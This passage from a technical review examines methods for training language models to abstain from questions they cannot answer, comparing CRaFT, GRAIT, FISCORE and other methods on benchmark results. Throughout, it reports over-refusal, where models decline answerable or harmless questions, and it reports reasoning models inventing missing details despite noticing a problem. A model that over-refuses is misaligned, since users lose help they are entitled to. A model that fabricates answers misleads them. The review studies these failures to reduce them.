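Using certainty sometimes adds very little at equal coverage. For LLaMA3 on TriviaQA, the full method and the version with rehearsal alone refused almost the same share of questions (45.6% and 45.8%), and the full method gave 0.5 points more right answers and 0.3 points fewer wrong ones. The full method helped LLaMA2 more, giving exactly as many right answers as rehearsal alone and 2.8 points fewer wrong ones.

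The benefit of rehearsal also depends on the number of rehearsed questions, which is 1,000 in the main results. On MMLU with LLaMA3, THS was 34.0 with 1,000 questions, 27.7 to 31.2 with other numbers, and 27.2 without rehearsal. On ARC-Challenge, it was 21.4 with 1,000 questions, 13.8 to 15.9 with other numbers, and 13.9 without rehearsal. Most of the benefit with LLaMA3 therefore appears at 1,000 questions. On open questions with LLaMA2, the number made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust, since CRaFT beat correctness-only data at every number tested.

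### Choosing refusal examples by their gradients

In April 2025, Zhu and colleagues published GRAIT (Gradient-Driven Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning), which drops both certainty and rehearsal. It sorts questions by correctness, then uses gradients to predict how training on each refusal example would change the model.

For a question x, let g(x) be the gradient of the error when the target is a refusal. G_unknown is the average of these gradients over the unknown questions. G_known is the average over the known questions, also with a refusal as the target, so it points towards the unwanted habit of refusing them. GRAIT calculates two scores:

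refusal influence = ⟨g(x), G_unknown⟩

stable influence = ⟨g(x), G_unknown − G_known⟩

The first is high if training on x would help the model to refuse unknown questions in general. GRAIT keeps the examples with the highest refusal influence. The second subtracts the push towards refusing known questions, and GRAIT uses it to decide how heavily each chosen example counts in training:

weight = e^(stable influence / τ) / average of e^(stable influence / τ)

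The average weight is 1. The temperature, τ, controls how far the weights spread and was 0.05 in the main experiments. Suppose two examples both have a refusal influence of 0.5, but one pushes known questions towards refusal by 0.3 and the other by 0.4. Their stable influences are 0.2 and 0.1, and their weights are 1.76 and 0.24. With τ at 1, the weights would be 1.05 and 0.95.

A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so Zhu and colleagues calculate gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress them further by random projection. They calculate each question's gradients only once, instead of trying every training example on every test question.

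The derivation of the second score rests on two conflicting assumptions. The first is that gradients for refusals and for answers are at right angles on average, so refusal training hardly changes the error on answers. The second is that whenever the error for refusing a known question falls, the error for answering it rises by the same amount, so refusal training would change the error on answers a great deal. The second assumption is also not generally true of the error used in training, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. If the probability of refusing a known question rises from 1% to 2% and the probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 89%, the refusal error falls by 0.69 and the answer error rises by 0.01. The weights may still be a useful rule of thumb, but the derivation does not prove that they are the right ones.

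Both methods in the next table use the same lighter tuning.

| Model and test | CRaFT: right / wrong / refused | GRAIT: right / wrong / refused | THS, CRaFT | THS, GRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, MMLU | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 | 43.5 / 27.1 / 29.4 | 12.5 | 20.1 |
| LLaMA2, ARC-Challenge | 54.7 / 35.9 / 9.4 | 55.2 / 26.5 / 18.3 | 12.6 | 24.2 |
| LLaMA2, TriviaQA | 47.8 / 28.1 / 24.1 | 43.6 / 18.4 / 38.0 | 14.8 | 22.0 |
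| LLaMA2, Natural Questions | 26.7 / 62.0 / 11.3 | 20.8 / 49.7 / 29.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA3, MMLU | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 | 50.4 / 6.9 / 42.7 | 34.0 | 36.4 |
| LLaMA3, ARC-Challenge | 74.1 / 12.7 / 13.2 | 70.2 / 8.7 / 21.1 | 21.4 | 34.3 |
| LLaMA3, TriviaQA | 57.8 / 27.7 / 14.5 | 55.3 / 18.3 / 26.4 | 2.0 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA3, Natural Questions | 27.0 / 57.6 / 15.4 | 21.9 / 38.8 / 39.3 | −12.0 | −4.4 |

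(The paper prints a THS of 0.0 for GRAIT with LLaMA2 on Natural Questions, but its own rates give 0.6.)

GRAIT scored higher than CRaFT in seven of the eight tests, but it refused more questions in all eight and gave fewer right answers in seven. For LLaMA2 on MMLU, though, wrong answers fell by nine percentage points while right answers fell by only 0.4. GRAIT also did better there than the version of CRaFT that used certainty alone, which gave 39.7% right answers and 31.0% wrong ones. Both refused 29% of questions, so the gradient method's advantage in that case came from better selection of which questions to refuse.

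The weights, the part of GRAIT meant to limit over-refusal, had a small but consistent effect. They raised the share of right answers by 0.3 to 1.7 points in every test and changed the share of wrong answers little. On MMLU, THS stayed between 35.5 and 36.6 when the temperature was varied.

The choice of answer examples mattered much more, although neither formula covers it. With LLaMA3 on MMLU, GRAIT scored 36.4 using the known questions with the highest correctness, 20.0 using random ones and 12.9 using those with the lowest. The random version did no better than correctness-only data (20.4), even though it still used gradients to select its refusal examples. Much of the gap again comes from the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty were one point instead of two, the three versions would score 43.5, 40.9 and 38.7.

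Selecting refusals near the average gradient may also favour one kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes wrong answers based on a model's associations with the subject from wrong answers without that basis. A LLaMA model trained to refuse 1,000 questions that led to errors without that basis refused 82% of new questions like them, but only 28% of questions that led to errors based on associations. Mistaking Rockford's airport for one in Chicago is an error based on association, and typical refusal examples may do little to prevent it.

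### Whether over-refusal can be removed entirely

Zhu and colleagues think over-refusal can't be eliminated because the wanted and unwanted effects of refusal examples have a correlation of 0.886. Their gradient measurements fit this view. The average refusal gradient has an inner product of 0.513 with itself, five times the figure for answers. Every refusal example has the same short reply as its target, so the examples push the model in much the same direction whatever the question.

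The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Both measures multiply the same example's gradient by an average, so examples with larger gradients tend to score higher on both. Comparing only the directions of the gradients would remove this effect. A correlation of 0.886 also leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and it doesn't measure the size of the unwanted push. If that push were always half the useful one, the correlation would be perfect, but a model might still learn to refuse only the questions it doesn't know.

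*BARREL* (2025), which trains reasoning models to admit ignorance, also infers a limit to supervised fine-tuning. In its experiments, right answers and mistaken refusals added up to nearly the same total throughout. We would expect this if training changed which questions the model refused but not what it knew, since the model would either answer or wrongly refuse each question it knew. A constant total is compatible with any amount of over-refusal, including none.

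### Full and low-rank tuning

Zhu and colleagues originally used two tuning methods: full tuning, which updates every parameter, for open questions and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for multiple choice. LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and adds a correction to some of the model's tables of weights. For a table M, the new table is:

M + (α/r) × BA

Training changes only B and A, two narrow tables that share a side of length r. If M is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With r set to 64, as in these experiments, B and A together contain about 524,000, or 3% as many. The correction is scaled by α, which was set to 16.

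In *GRAIT*, Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for both formats to make the comparison fair. For the earlier methods, the multiple-choice results are the same in both papers, but most of the open-question results are new. The table shows how THS changed.

| Model and test | Correctness only, full | Correctness only, LoRA | CRaFT, full | CRaFT, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, TriviaQA | 19.7 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
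| LLaMA2, Natural Questions | 4.7 | −2.2 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA3, TriviaQA | 18.8 | −0.5 | 21.5 | 2.0 |
| LLaMA3, Natural Questions | −0.1 | −25.6 | 0.4 | −12.0 |

CRaFT beat correctness-only data in all four tests, so changing the tuning method did not affect their ranking. However, the method affected TriviaQA scores more than the data did. Changing the method moved THS by 8.5 to 19.5 points, while changing the data moved it by 2.5 to 4.8. GRAIT's lead over CRaFT on TriviaQA also depends on the method. With LoRA, GRAIT scored 22.0 and 18.5 for the two models, slightly less than CRaFT scored with full tuning.

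The fall from 21.5 to 2.0 for LLaMA3 mainly reflects a less cautious model. With LoRA, CRaFT refused 14.5% of the TriviaQA questions instead of 45.6%. Right answers rose from 43.5% to 57.8%, and wrong ones from 10.9% to 27.7%. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong one lost a point, the score would fall only from 32.6 to 30.1.

The THS of 2.0 is also misleading, because it makes refusals that seem to have been well chosen look scarcely better than random. Plain tuning with LoRA gave 60.0% right answers and 40.0% wrong ones. Compared with that model, CRaFT gave 2.2 points fewer right answers and 12.3 points fewer wrong ones. The low score comes largely from the accuracy the model lost in tuning. The comparison with plain tuning somewhat overstates CRaFT's benefit, because plain tuning also trains the model on facts it didn't know, which can do extra damage.

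With LoRA, CRaFT achieved the claimed result in one case. On TriviaQA, LLaMA3 gave more right answers than with correctness-only data (57.8% against 56.6%), fewer wrong ones and slightly fewer refusals. The gap on Natural Questions was much larger but deserves less weight, because the correctness-only model never refused there, which is odd given that it refused 15% of the easier TriviaQA questions.

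We can't attribute these changes to LoRA alone, because the learning rate changed as well. It was 0.000008 for LLaMA3 with full tuning and 0.0002 with LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much the learning rate can matter. Its first comparison of the two tuning methods on recognising unsafe prompts was inconclusive. With a better learning rate for each method, LoRA gained 1.9 points and the two were equivalent, at 84.5% and 84.1%. A fair test of CRaFT would likewise tune the learning rate separately for each method and repeat the training several times.

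### Results from other groups

Son and colleagues trained three models with CRaFT for their study of refusal, using full tuning and a lower learning rate. Their results on TriviaQA confirm that the method reduces wrong answers, but also show that it can make models refuse questions they could have answered correctly.

| Model | Before: right / wrong / refused | After CRaFT: right / wrong / refused |
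|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 19.8 / 17.2 | 51.6 / 8.7 / 39.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.3 / 30.3 / 24.5 | 43.8 / 11.0 / 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2 / 19.6 / 12.2 | 53.3 / 9.2 / 37.5 |

Qwen's right answers fell by 1.4 points and its wrong answers by 19, but Llama and Gemma lost more right answers than wrong ones. All three still improved on THS, with scores of about 24 for Qwen, 27 for Llama and 21 for Gemma.

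The training also had side effects. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 65.5% to 42.3%, and Qwen's fell from 62.6% to 37.5%. Both models' accuracy recovered fully after further training on safety data, so they had not lost the skill. Llama also refused 59.6% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, up from 26.4%, while Gemma's rate fell from 82.8% to 68.6%. Training a model to admit ignorance can therefore raise or lower its rate of safety refusals.

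Son and colleagues did not train models on correctness-only data, so their results can't show whether CRaFT improves on it. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested R-Tuning but not CRaFT. Their version of R-Tuning used repeated sampling to decide which questions to refuse, and Natural Questions for training. Llama 3.1 8B then refused 57% of new questions from that collection, and its right answers fell from 38.7% to 24.8%. On ARC-Challenge it refused 88%, compared with 4% for the correctness-only LLaMA3 that Zhu and colleagues had trained on multiple-choice questions. Over-refusal can thus range from slight to severe within one family of methods, so a new method's advantage will depend heavily on which version it is compared with.

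Neither group compares models at equal coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this comparison for a model trained to refuse by reinforcement learning. The researchers had the model from before that training answer everything, then discarded its least confident answers until its coverage matched the trained model's. When they used the best confidence measures, the trained model's advantage largely disappeared, and the remaining advantage came mostly from better answers rather than better choices about what to refuse.

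*DeclineCraft* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. It compared three models trained to refuse with the models they started from, and found that training shifted the balance between answering and refusing without improving the trade-off. None of the three used CRaFT or GRAIT, but the same explanation fits most of CRaFT's results. An experiment that could rule it out would take little work. It would discard the correctness-only model's least confident answers until that model refuses as often as CRaFT, then count the right answers that remain.

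## Refusal on kinds of question not seen in training

Refusal training covers a few thousand questions, often from a single collection, but users can ask the trained model about anything. The training data don't determine how the model will treat new kinds of question, because several patterns of refusal would fit the same examples.

A model trained to answer questions about birthplaces, but to refuse when the person is little known, could learn to refuse whenever it has no clear answer, to refuse questions that contain unusual names, or simply to refuse more often. Any of these habits would reduce errors on new questions about birthplaces, but they should lead to different results on other kinds of question. A model that relies on its certainty should refuse less often when the questions are easier, whatever the subject. A model that relies on surface features should refuse based on how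 a question looks instead of what it knows. A model that has just become more cautious should refuse more often on every task, including those that require no facts.

### Training on one collection and testing on three others

An and Xu trained models on 15,000 ParaRel questions and tested them on new ParaRel questions and on questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They compared three supervised methods, which choose refusals by correctness (R-Tuning), string entropy (R-Tuning-U) or semantic entropy. They also tested two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. One used semantic entropy, and the other was their own method, FISCORE. The table shows the percentage of all test questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly.

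| Method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| R-Tuning | 40.5 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| R-Tuning-U | 40.5 | 20.4 | 10.3 | 28.0 |
| Semantic-entropy tuning | 45.9 | 24.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on semantic entropy | 35.1 | 47.3 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
| FISCORE | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

The supervised methods reduced the model's share of right answers by at most 8.3 points on ParaRel but by more than half on every other collection. Qwen2.5-7B's share fell even more on TriviaQA, from 51.7% to between 10.7% and 15.1% after supervised training, but was 51.3% with FISCORE.

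Some of the lost answers may have become wrong answers instead of refusals. We can estimate how many questions each Llama model refused from An and Xu's F1 scores if we assume that training produced no right answers to questions the initial model got wrong. Each cell in the next table gives the percentages of known and unknown questions refused, in that order. If training produced some new right answers, the models must have refused more known questions than the table shows.

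| Test questions | R-Tuning | Semantic-entropy tuning | Reinforcement learning on semantic entropy | FISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 14 / 75 | 1 / 61 | 22 / 76 | – |
| TriviaQA | 51 / 73 | 55 / 75 | 21 / 63 | 5 / 50 |
| Natural Questions | 56 / 75 | 58 / 76 | 52 / 76 | 34 / 68 |
| SciQ | 71 / 81 | 82 / 86 | 11 / 41 | 14 / 46 |

(The assumption can't hold for FISCORE on ParaRel, where right answers rose above the initial level.)

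R-Tuning's refusal rates did not follow the model's error rates. The initial model got 51% of ParaRel questions wrong and only 35% of SciQ questions, but after R-Tuning the model refused about 45% of ParaRel and 74% of SciQ. It still refused unknown questions more often than known ones, so it had learned something about which questions it could answer, but the gap was 61 points on ParaRel and only 10 on SciQ. A stricter certainty threshold could explain some of the extra refusals on SciQ, but if the model's certainty were a reliable signal of what it could answer, those refusals would still fall mainly on unknown questions.

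After semantic-entropy tuning, which chooses training examples by certainty, the model still refused known and unknown science questions at almost the same rate. Labelling examples by certainty doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use certainty when deciding whether to refuse, so Chen and colleagues' better results on new collections may be due more to other parts of their method.

An and Xu also tried two prompts on the untrained model, one allowing "I don't know" and one asking for "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after each answer. With Llama3-8B, the better prompt had a higher F1_rel, their combined score for answering and refusing, than all three supervised methods on every new collection. On ParaRel, where the questions were like those used in training, R-Tuning scored 79.0 and the better prompt 69.3.

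### How FISCORE rewards each answer

Semantic entropy gives a whole question one certainty score, even when some of the model's answers recur more often than others, whereas FISCORE scores each answer separately. The model answers a training question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". A small entailment model then groups the answers by meaning. The confidence reward, R_c, is 1 if an answer marked "sure" is in a group of at least five, or if one marked "unsure" is in a smaller group, and 0 otherwise.

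The answer reward, R_a, is 1 if the answer matches the key. A format reward, R_f, reaches 1 when the reply has the required layout, and the other two rewards count only then. The total is:

reward = R_c + 4R_a + 2R_f

Suppose that in ten replies the model gives the right answer six times and four different wrong answers. A right answer earns 7 points if marked "sure" and 6 if marked "unsure". A wrong answer earns 2 points if marked "sure" and 3 if marked "unsure". To score each reply, the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the ten replies from that reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the ten rewards. If the model marks all ten answers "sure", the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.45, so each right answer scores +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

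In one of the paper's examples, two trained models were asked which mythical beings lived on the slopes of Mount Etna. Each answered "Cyclops" seven times and "Centaurs" three times. The model trained on semantic entropy marked every answer "sure". The FISCORE model marked the Cyclops answers "sure" and the Centaurs answers "unsure", so its certainty could vary between answers to the same question.

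FISCORE can still reinforce confident errors. If six of the ten answers to a question are the same wrong answer and the other four are also wrong, every reply gets an answer reward of zero, and the model earns an extra point for being "sure" of the common error. An and Xu removed training questions with a semantic entropy below 1, which excludes questions where all ten answers agree. But this question would stay in if the other four answers all differed from each other, because its entropy would be 1.23.

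### Which part of FISCORE helps

Unlike supervised tuning, FISCORE uses reinforcement learning, judges each answer, and rewards correct answers directly. It also lets the model write an answer before deciding whether to trust it, whereas the supervised models must answer or refuse immediately.

The intermediate method, reinforcement learning on semantic entropy, helps separate these causes. It used the same processed training data as semantic-entropy tuning but FISCORE's reply format. Switching from semantic-entropy tuning to this method raised right answers on TriviaQA from 24.0% to 47.3%, which is 23 of the 38 points that FISCORE gained over semantic-entropy tuning. The switch accounts for 37 of 43 points on SciQ but only 4 of 12 on Natural Questions. Much of the improvement must therefore come from reinforcement learning, the new format or both, rather than from a finer measure of certainty.

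An and Xu attribute the remaining gap mainly to judging each answer separately. The answer key is another likely cause. FISCORE counts a right answer four times as much as a correct "sure" or "unsure", so it trains the model to answer correctly as well as to refuse. It raised Llama's right answers on ParaRel by 10.6 points, while reinforcement learning on semantic entropy lowered them by 13.7.

When An and Xu set the weight of the answer reward to zero, Qwen refused almost every question. Without that reward, a model can get the full confidence reward by giving ten different answers and calling itself "unsure" each time. Increasing the weight steadily improved the results. The published comparisons don't include an experiment that keeps the answer reward and removes the confidence reward, so they don't show how much the confidence reward adds.

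FISCORE's replies took roughly three to four times as long to generate as the initial model's, because the model writes a full answer even to questions it then refuses.

### Training only on what the model can recall

Becker and colleagues instead changed the answers in the training data. Their method, Recall Rewrite, starts from general requests with human-written responses and splits each response into separate claims. For every claim that requires factual knowledge, a helper model writes five questions, and the initial model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one.

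The helper model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. For Qwen 3 4B, this step removed about a fifth of the factual claims and produced 302 refusals among 3,467 examples. The refusals answer ordinary requests, so trick questions about invented things are a new kind of question for the trained model.

Becker and colleagues tested the model on UnknownBench, using equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The benchmark combines FalseQA (questions with false premises), NEC (questions about invented things) and RefuNQ (real questions with nouns replaced by invented ones). Each cell gives the percentage of unanswerable questions refused, then the percentage of answerable questions refused, calculated from the published precision and recall.

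| Collection | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57 / 12 | 64 / 23 |
| NEC | 44 / 12 | 66 / 27 |
| RefuNQ | 51 / 24 | 79 / 47 |

On NEC, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by 22 points and refusals of answerable ones by 15, so the model became somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart. On FalseQA, mistaken refusals rose by more than correct ones, and overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%. The F1 score for refusals does not reflect this loss, since it improved on all three collections.

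As with biographies, the rest of the training data mattered. The versions trained with the same number of refusals but with half or all of the factual claims unknown refused no more unanswerable questions on NEC and RefuNQ than the model with ordinary fine-tuning, and more of their refusals were mistaken.

Other results support both the certainty explanation and the general-caution one. When the Recall Rewrite model refused to write a biography, the ordinary model almost always made false claims about that person, which suggests that the refusals depended on what the model knew. But the Recall Rewrite model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were creative-writing tasks, where a model is free to invent details.

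### Low certainty and questions with no answer

A model of this size may not know the answers to many of the answerable questions in UnknownBench. If so, refusing to answer them would be correct by the standard used in refusal training, but the benchmark counts it as an error. Not knowing an answer is a different problem from a question having no answer, and certainty detects only some cases of each.

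*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give but does not mention the dog's weight. If a model assumes a 20 kg dog every time, it will always answer "100 mg", so the entropy of its answers is zero even though the question has no single answer.

| | The model's answers agree | The model's answers vary |
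|---|---|---|
| The question has an answer | Capital of France | A stranger's birthday |
| The question has no answer | The dog's dose, if the model always assumes the same weight | Lifespan of an invented animal |

The columns of this table differ in certainty, and a test such as UnknownBench distinguishes the rows. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes the dog's case as answering a different question from the one the user asked, and argues that a confidence measure can miss such errors because the model misinterprets the question. The model may have learned the correct dose for a 20 kg dog and still make this error.

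AbstentionBench covers six reasons to refuse: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since training, the question is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. A reply counts as a refusal if it expresses doubt or points out the problem, even without the words "I don't know".

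Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. The models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows but poorly on most other kinds. The share of unanswerable questions they refused ranged from nearly all in one dataset of unknown facts to almost none in MediQ, a dataset of medical questions. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

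They also tested versions of one model, Tülu 3, saved at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training generally increased refusals of unanswerable questions. The exception was questions whose background lacked a detail. Refusals of these fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the data had few examples of them. Training can thus improve refusal on some kinds of question and weaken it on others, which a single change in caution can't easily explain.

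Training models to reason at length made them worse at refusing. Two reasoning models refused 24% less often on average than the models they started from, even on mathematics, where reasoning had improved their accuracy. They often invented missing information instead of refusing. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt, but their final answers usually left it out.

### Models that notice a problem but still answer

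Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs that reasoning models recognise an impossible question before they answer it. They gave five open models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. The models refused only 17% to 54% of the impossible problems.

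In some failures, the model invented an answer. One model calculated the savings on an appliance by adding a $9.99 delivery charge that was not in the problem. In other failures, the model kept reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, even after writing that information was missing. When Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning in these latter cases and asked for an immediate answer, the model gave a correct refusal at some point in more than half of them.

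They also trained probes on the models' activations to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were over 80% accurate. The probes learned from problems in the same collection, so they may partly detect how its creators altered the problems, but the activations evidently contained information about solvability that the models' final answers did not reflect.

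Liu and colleagues used a probe to monitor models' reasoning and intervened when the probe suggested that a problem had no solution. With this intervention, the weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, refused 61% of unsolvable problems, up from 17%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. For unsolvable problems, getting a model to refuse when it detects that there is no solution may help more than improving its certainty about facts.

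*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to say "I don't know", then tested it on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, 45% of them unanswerable and the rest answerable. The paper reports that the model also refuses some problems the benchmark counts as answerable. Whether such a refusal is an error depends on whether the model could have solved the problem, which the benchmark's labels don't show.

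### Current models when the right option is missing

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 194 questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version of each question, a wrong answer replaced the right one, so refusing was the only correct response. The models used high reasoning effort and answered each version three times.

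When the right answer was available, refusal rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol refused 0.2% of the time, the two Gemini models about 6%, and the three Claude models between 36% and 49%. Removing the right answer raised refusal rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points).

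A small increase in refusals doesn't always mean that a model refuses badly, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell when it is missing and should refuse both versions. But this can't fully explain Astra's results. Its reported accuracy implies that when the right answer was available, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and a wrong one only about 3% of the time. When the right answer was missing, Astra chose a wrong one about 26% of the time. So in most of the cases where it had answered correctly, it must have chosen a wrong option instead of refusing once the right one was removed.

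On multiple-choice questions, a model may compare the options without checking whether the best one is true. A method such as CRaFT, which measures certainty by how the model spreads its probability over the options, could miss this mistake because a poor option can receive most of the probability if the others are worse.

### Irrelevant documents

Refusal training may also not have covered prompts that contain documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tested Qwen 2.5 7B on short factual questions with no documents, with ten irrelevant documents, and with one helpful document among nine irrelevant ones. The table gives the percentage refused among questions the initial model could usually answer from memory.

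| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One helpful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.5 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 10.5 | 67.8 | 6.6 |
| Refusal training with irrelevant documents | 3.9 | 27.0 | 17.1 |

When given irrelevant documents, even the untrained model refused over a third of the questions it knew, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. The model still knows the answers, so it seems to refuse because the prompt lacks them. The bank system in *FinRAG-12B* is supposed to refuse in such cases, but for general knowledge questions this is over-refusal.

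The researchers reduced the problem by including irrelevant documents in the training data. The target was the true answer for questions the model could already answer and a refusal for the rest. With ten irrelevant documents, right answers and proper refusals made up 62.0% of responses, compared with 45.7% after R-Tuning and 29.0% without training. But when one document contained the answer, this model did worst of the three, at 78.7% compared with 86.3% without training. The documents in its training examples were never useful, and it sometimes ignored one that contained the answer.

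Another version of the training always included a helpful document and always used the true answer as the target. That model never refused, even when all the documents were irrelevant, so it avoided over-refusal but also missed every proper refusal. The results suggest that training needs both helpful and unhelpful documents, and some refusals, for the model to handle all three situations. However, a version that mixed these examples still did not produce good refusals. When the documents were irrelevant, it refused only 2.0% of known questions, but also only 8.6% of unknown ones.

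### Combining knowledge and safety training

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also change how it treats factual questions. Son and colleagues combined CRaFT with FalseReject, a safety method that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones that look similar. They tried each method alone, one after the other in both orders, and both together in a single run on mixed data. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B as percentages.

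| Training | TriviaQA: right / wrong / refused | Harmless prompts refused | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 / 19.8 / 17.2 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Knowledge only | 51.6 / 8.7 / 39.7 | 59.6 | 31.4 |
| Safety only | 48.5 / 19.2 / 32.3 | 12.4 | 64.8 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57.5 / 12.0 / 30.5 | 15.2 | 69.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42.2 / 8.3 / 49.5 | 74.8 | 95.4 |
| Both at once | 37.9 / 14.2 / 47.9 | 16.0 | 70.8 |

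Safety training alone nearly doubled refusals on TriviaQA. Right answers fell by 14.6 points and wrong ones by only 0.6, so the model refused more often without getting better at detecting its errors. Gemma 2 9B also lost far more right answers than wrong ones, but for Qwen 2.5 7B the larger drop was in wrong answers.

Teaching knowledge refusal first and safety second worked much better than the reverse. The second stage recovered about half of the right answers that Llama had lost to CRaFT. Gemma did even better. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 19.6% before any training to 8.8%, while its right answers fell by less than a point. When safety came first, all three models refused most harmless prompts and lost accuracy on TriviaQA and arithmetic.

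Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers in general if it comes first. Another possible explanation is the content of the final stage. FalseReject includes harmless requests that the model should answer, while CRaFT uses four refusals for every answer. The model may therefore regain its tendency to answer when training ends with FalseReject and lose it when training ends with CRaFT. Testing this would require changing the share of refusals in each stage while keeping the order fixed.

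The large rise in refusals of dangerous prompts may reflect something particular to AdvBench, the collection used for the last column. The untrained Llama refused only 21.4% of the dangerous prompts in AdvBench but every unsafe prompt in another collection, XSTest.

The two kinds of refusal involve similar changes in the models' activations. Son and colleagues compared activations on 213 matched sets of questions, each with an unknown subject, a dangerous request and an answerable version of both. The change from answerable to unknown resembled the change from harmless to dangerous, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best. Adding either change to the activations generally made the models refuse more questions they should have answered, though the effect was much stronger in Llama than in Gemma.

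A probe trained to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones also separated unknown from answerable questions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on unknown and answerable questions separated dangerous from harmless requests with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This makes it plausible that safety training spreads to factual questions through a shared tendency to refuse. But the unknown questions in these sets mostly concern fictional or unverifiable things, so the result may differ for real facts that the model never learned.

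## Certainty as a training reward or an answering threshold

Fixed refusal data reflect what a model could answer before training began. If the model learns to answer a question during training, its target for that question is still "I don't know". This is the dynamic conflict that Zhu and colleagues describe. Two other approaches avoid fixed targets. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's current replies throughout training. With an answering threshold, a program measures the model's certainty in each new answer and withholds those below a cut-off, so the model itself never learns to refuse.

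### Scoring answers and refusals

The most common reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) uses this reward, and in its headline example wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so answering beats refusing when p is above 50%, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 50%. If a refusal earns r points instead of 0, the break-even probability is (1 + r)/2, so a reward of 0.5 raises it to 75% and a reward of −0.5 lowers it to 25%.

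Most researchers use GRPO, the algorithm behind FISCORE. GRPO scores each reply against the others in its group. In a group of eight with two right answers, three wrong ones and three refusals, each right answer scores +1.44, each refusal +0.16 and each wrong answer −1.12. Training on this group therefore favours right answers strongly and refusals slightly.

### How refusal can take over

Gao and colleagues found that this reward can make a model refuse far too many questions within the first steps of training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. When each update used 64 questions, the model soon refused everything and stopped learning. When each update used more questions, the model kept answering some of them, but its accuracy still fell early in training.

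They traced the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, the most common type of mixed group that affects refusal. In a group of seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal scores +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. This makes refusing more likely before the model has had a chance to find the right answer.

Lowering the reward for refusals hardly helps. When a group has only two kinds of reply, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between their rewards, so the lone refusal scores +2.65 whether it earns 0 or −0.9. This would explain a puzzling result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, which trained separate models with different refusal rewards. With a refusal reward of −1, the same as for an error, the models answered nearly every question. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, even though answering breaks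 even at only a 5% chance of being correct, and raising the reward further changed coverage little. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9% of TriviaQA questions with a refusal reward of −0.5 and 72.7% with a reward of +0.5.

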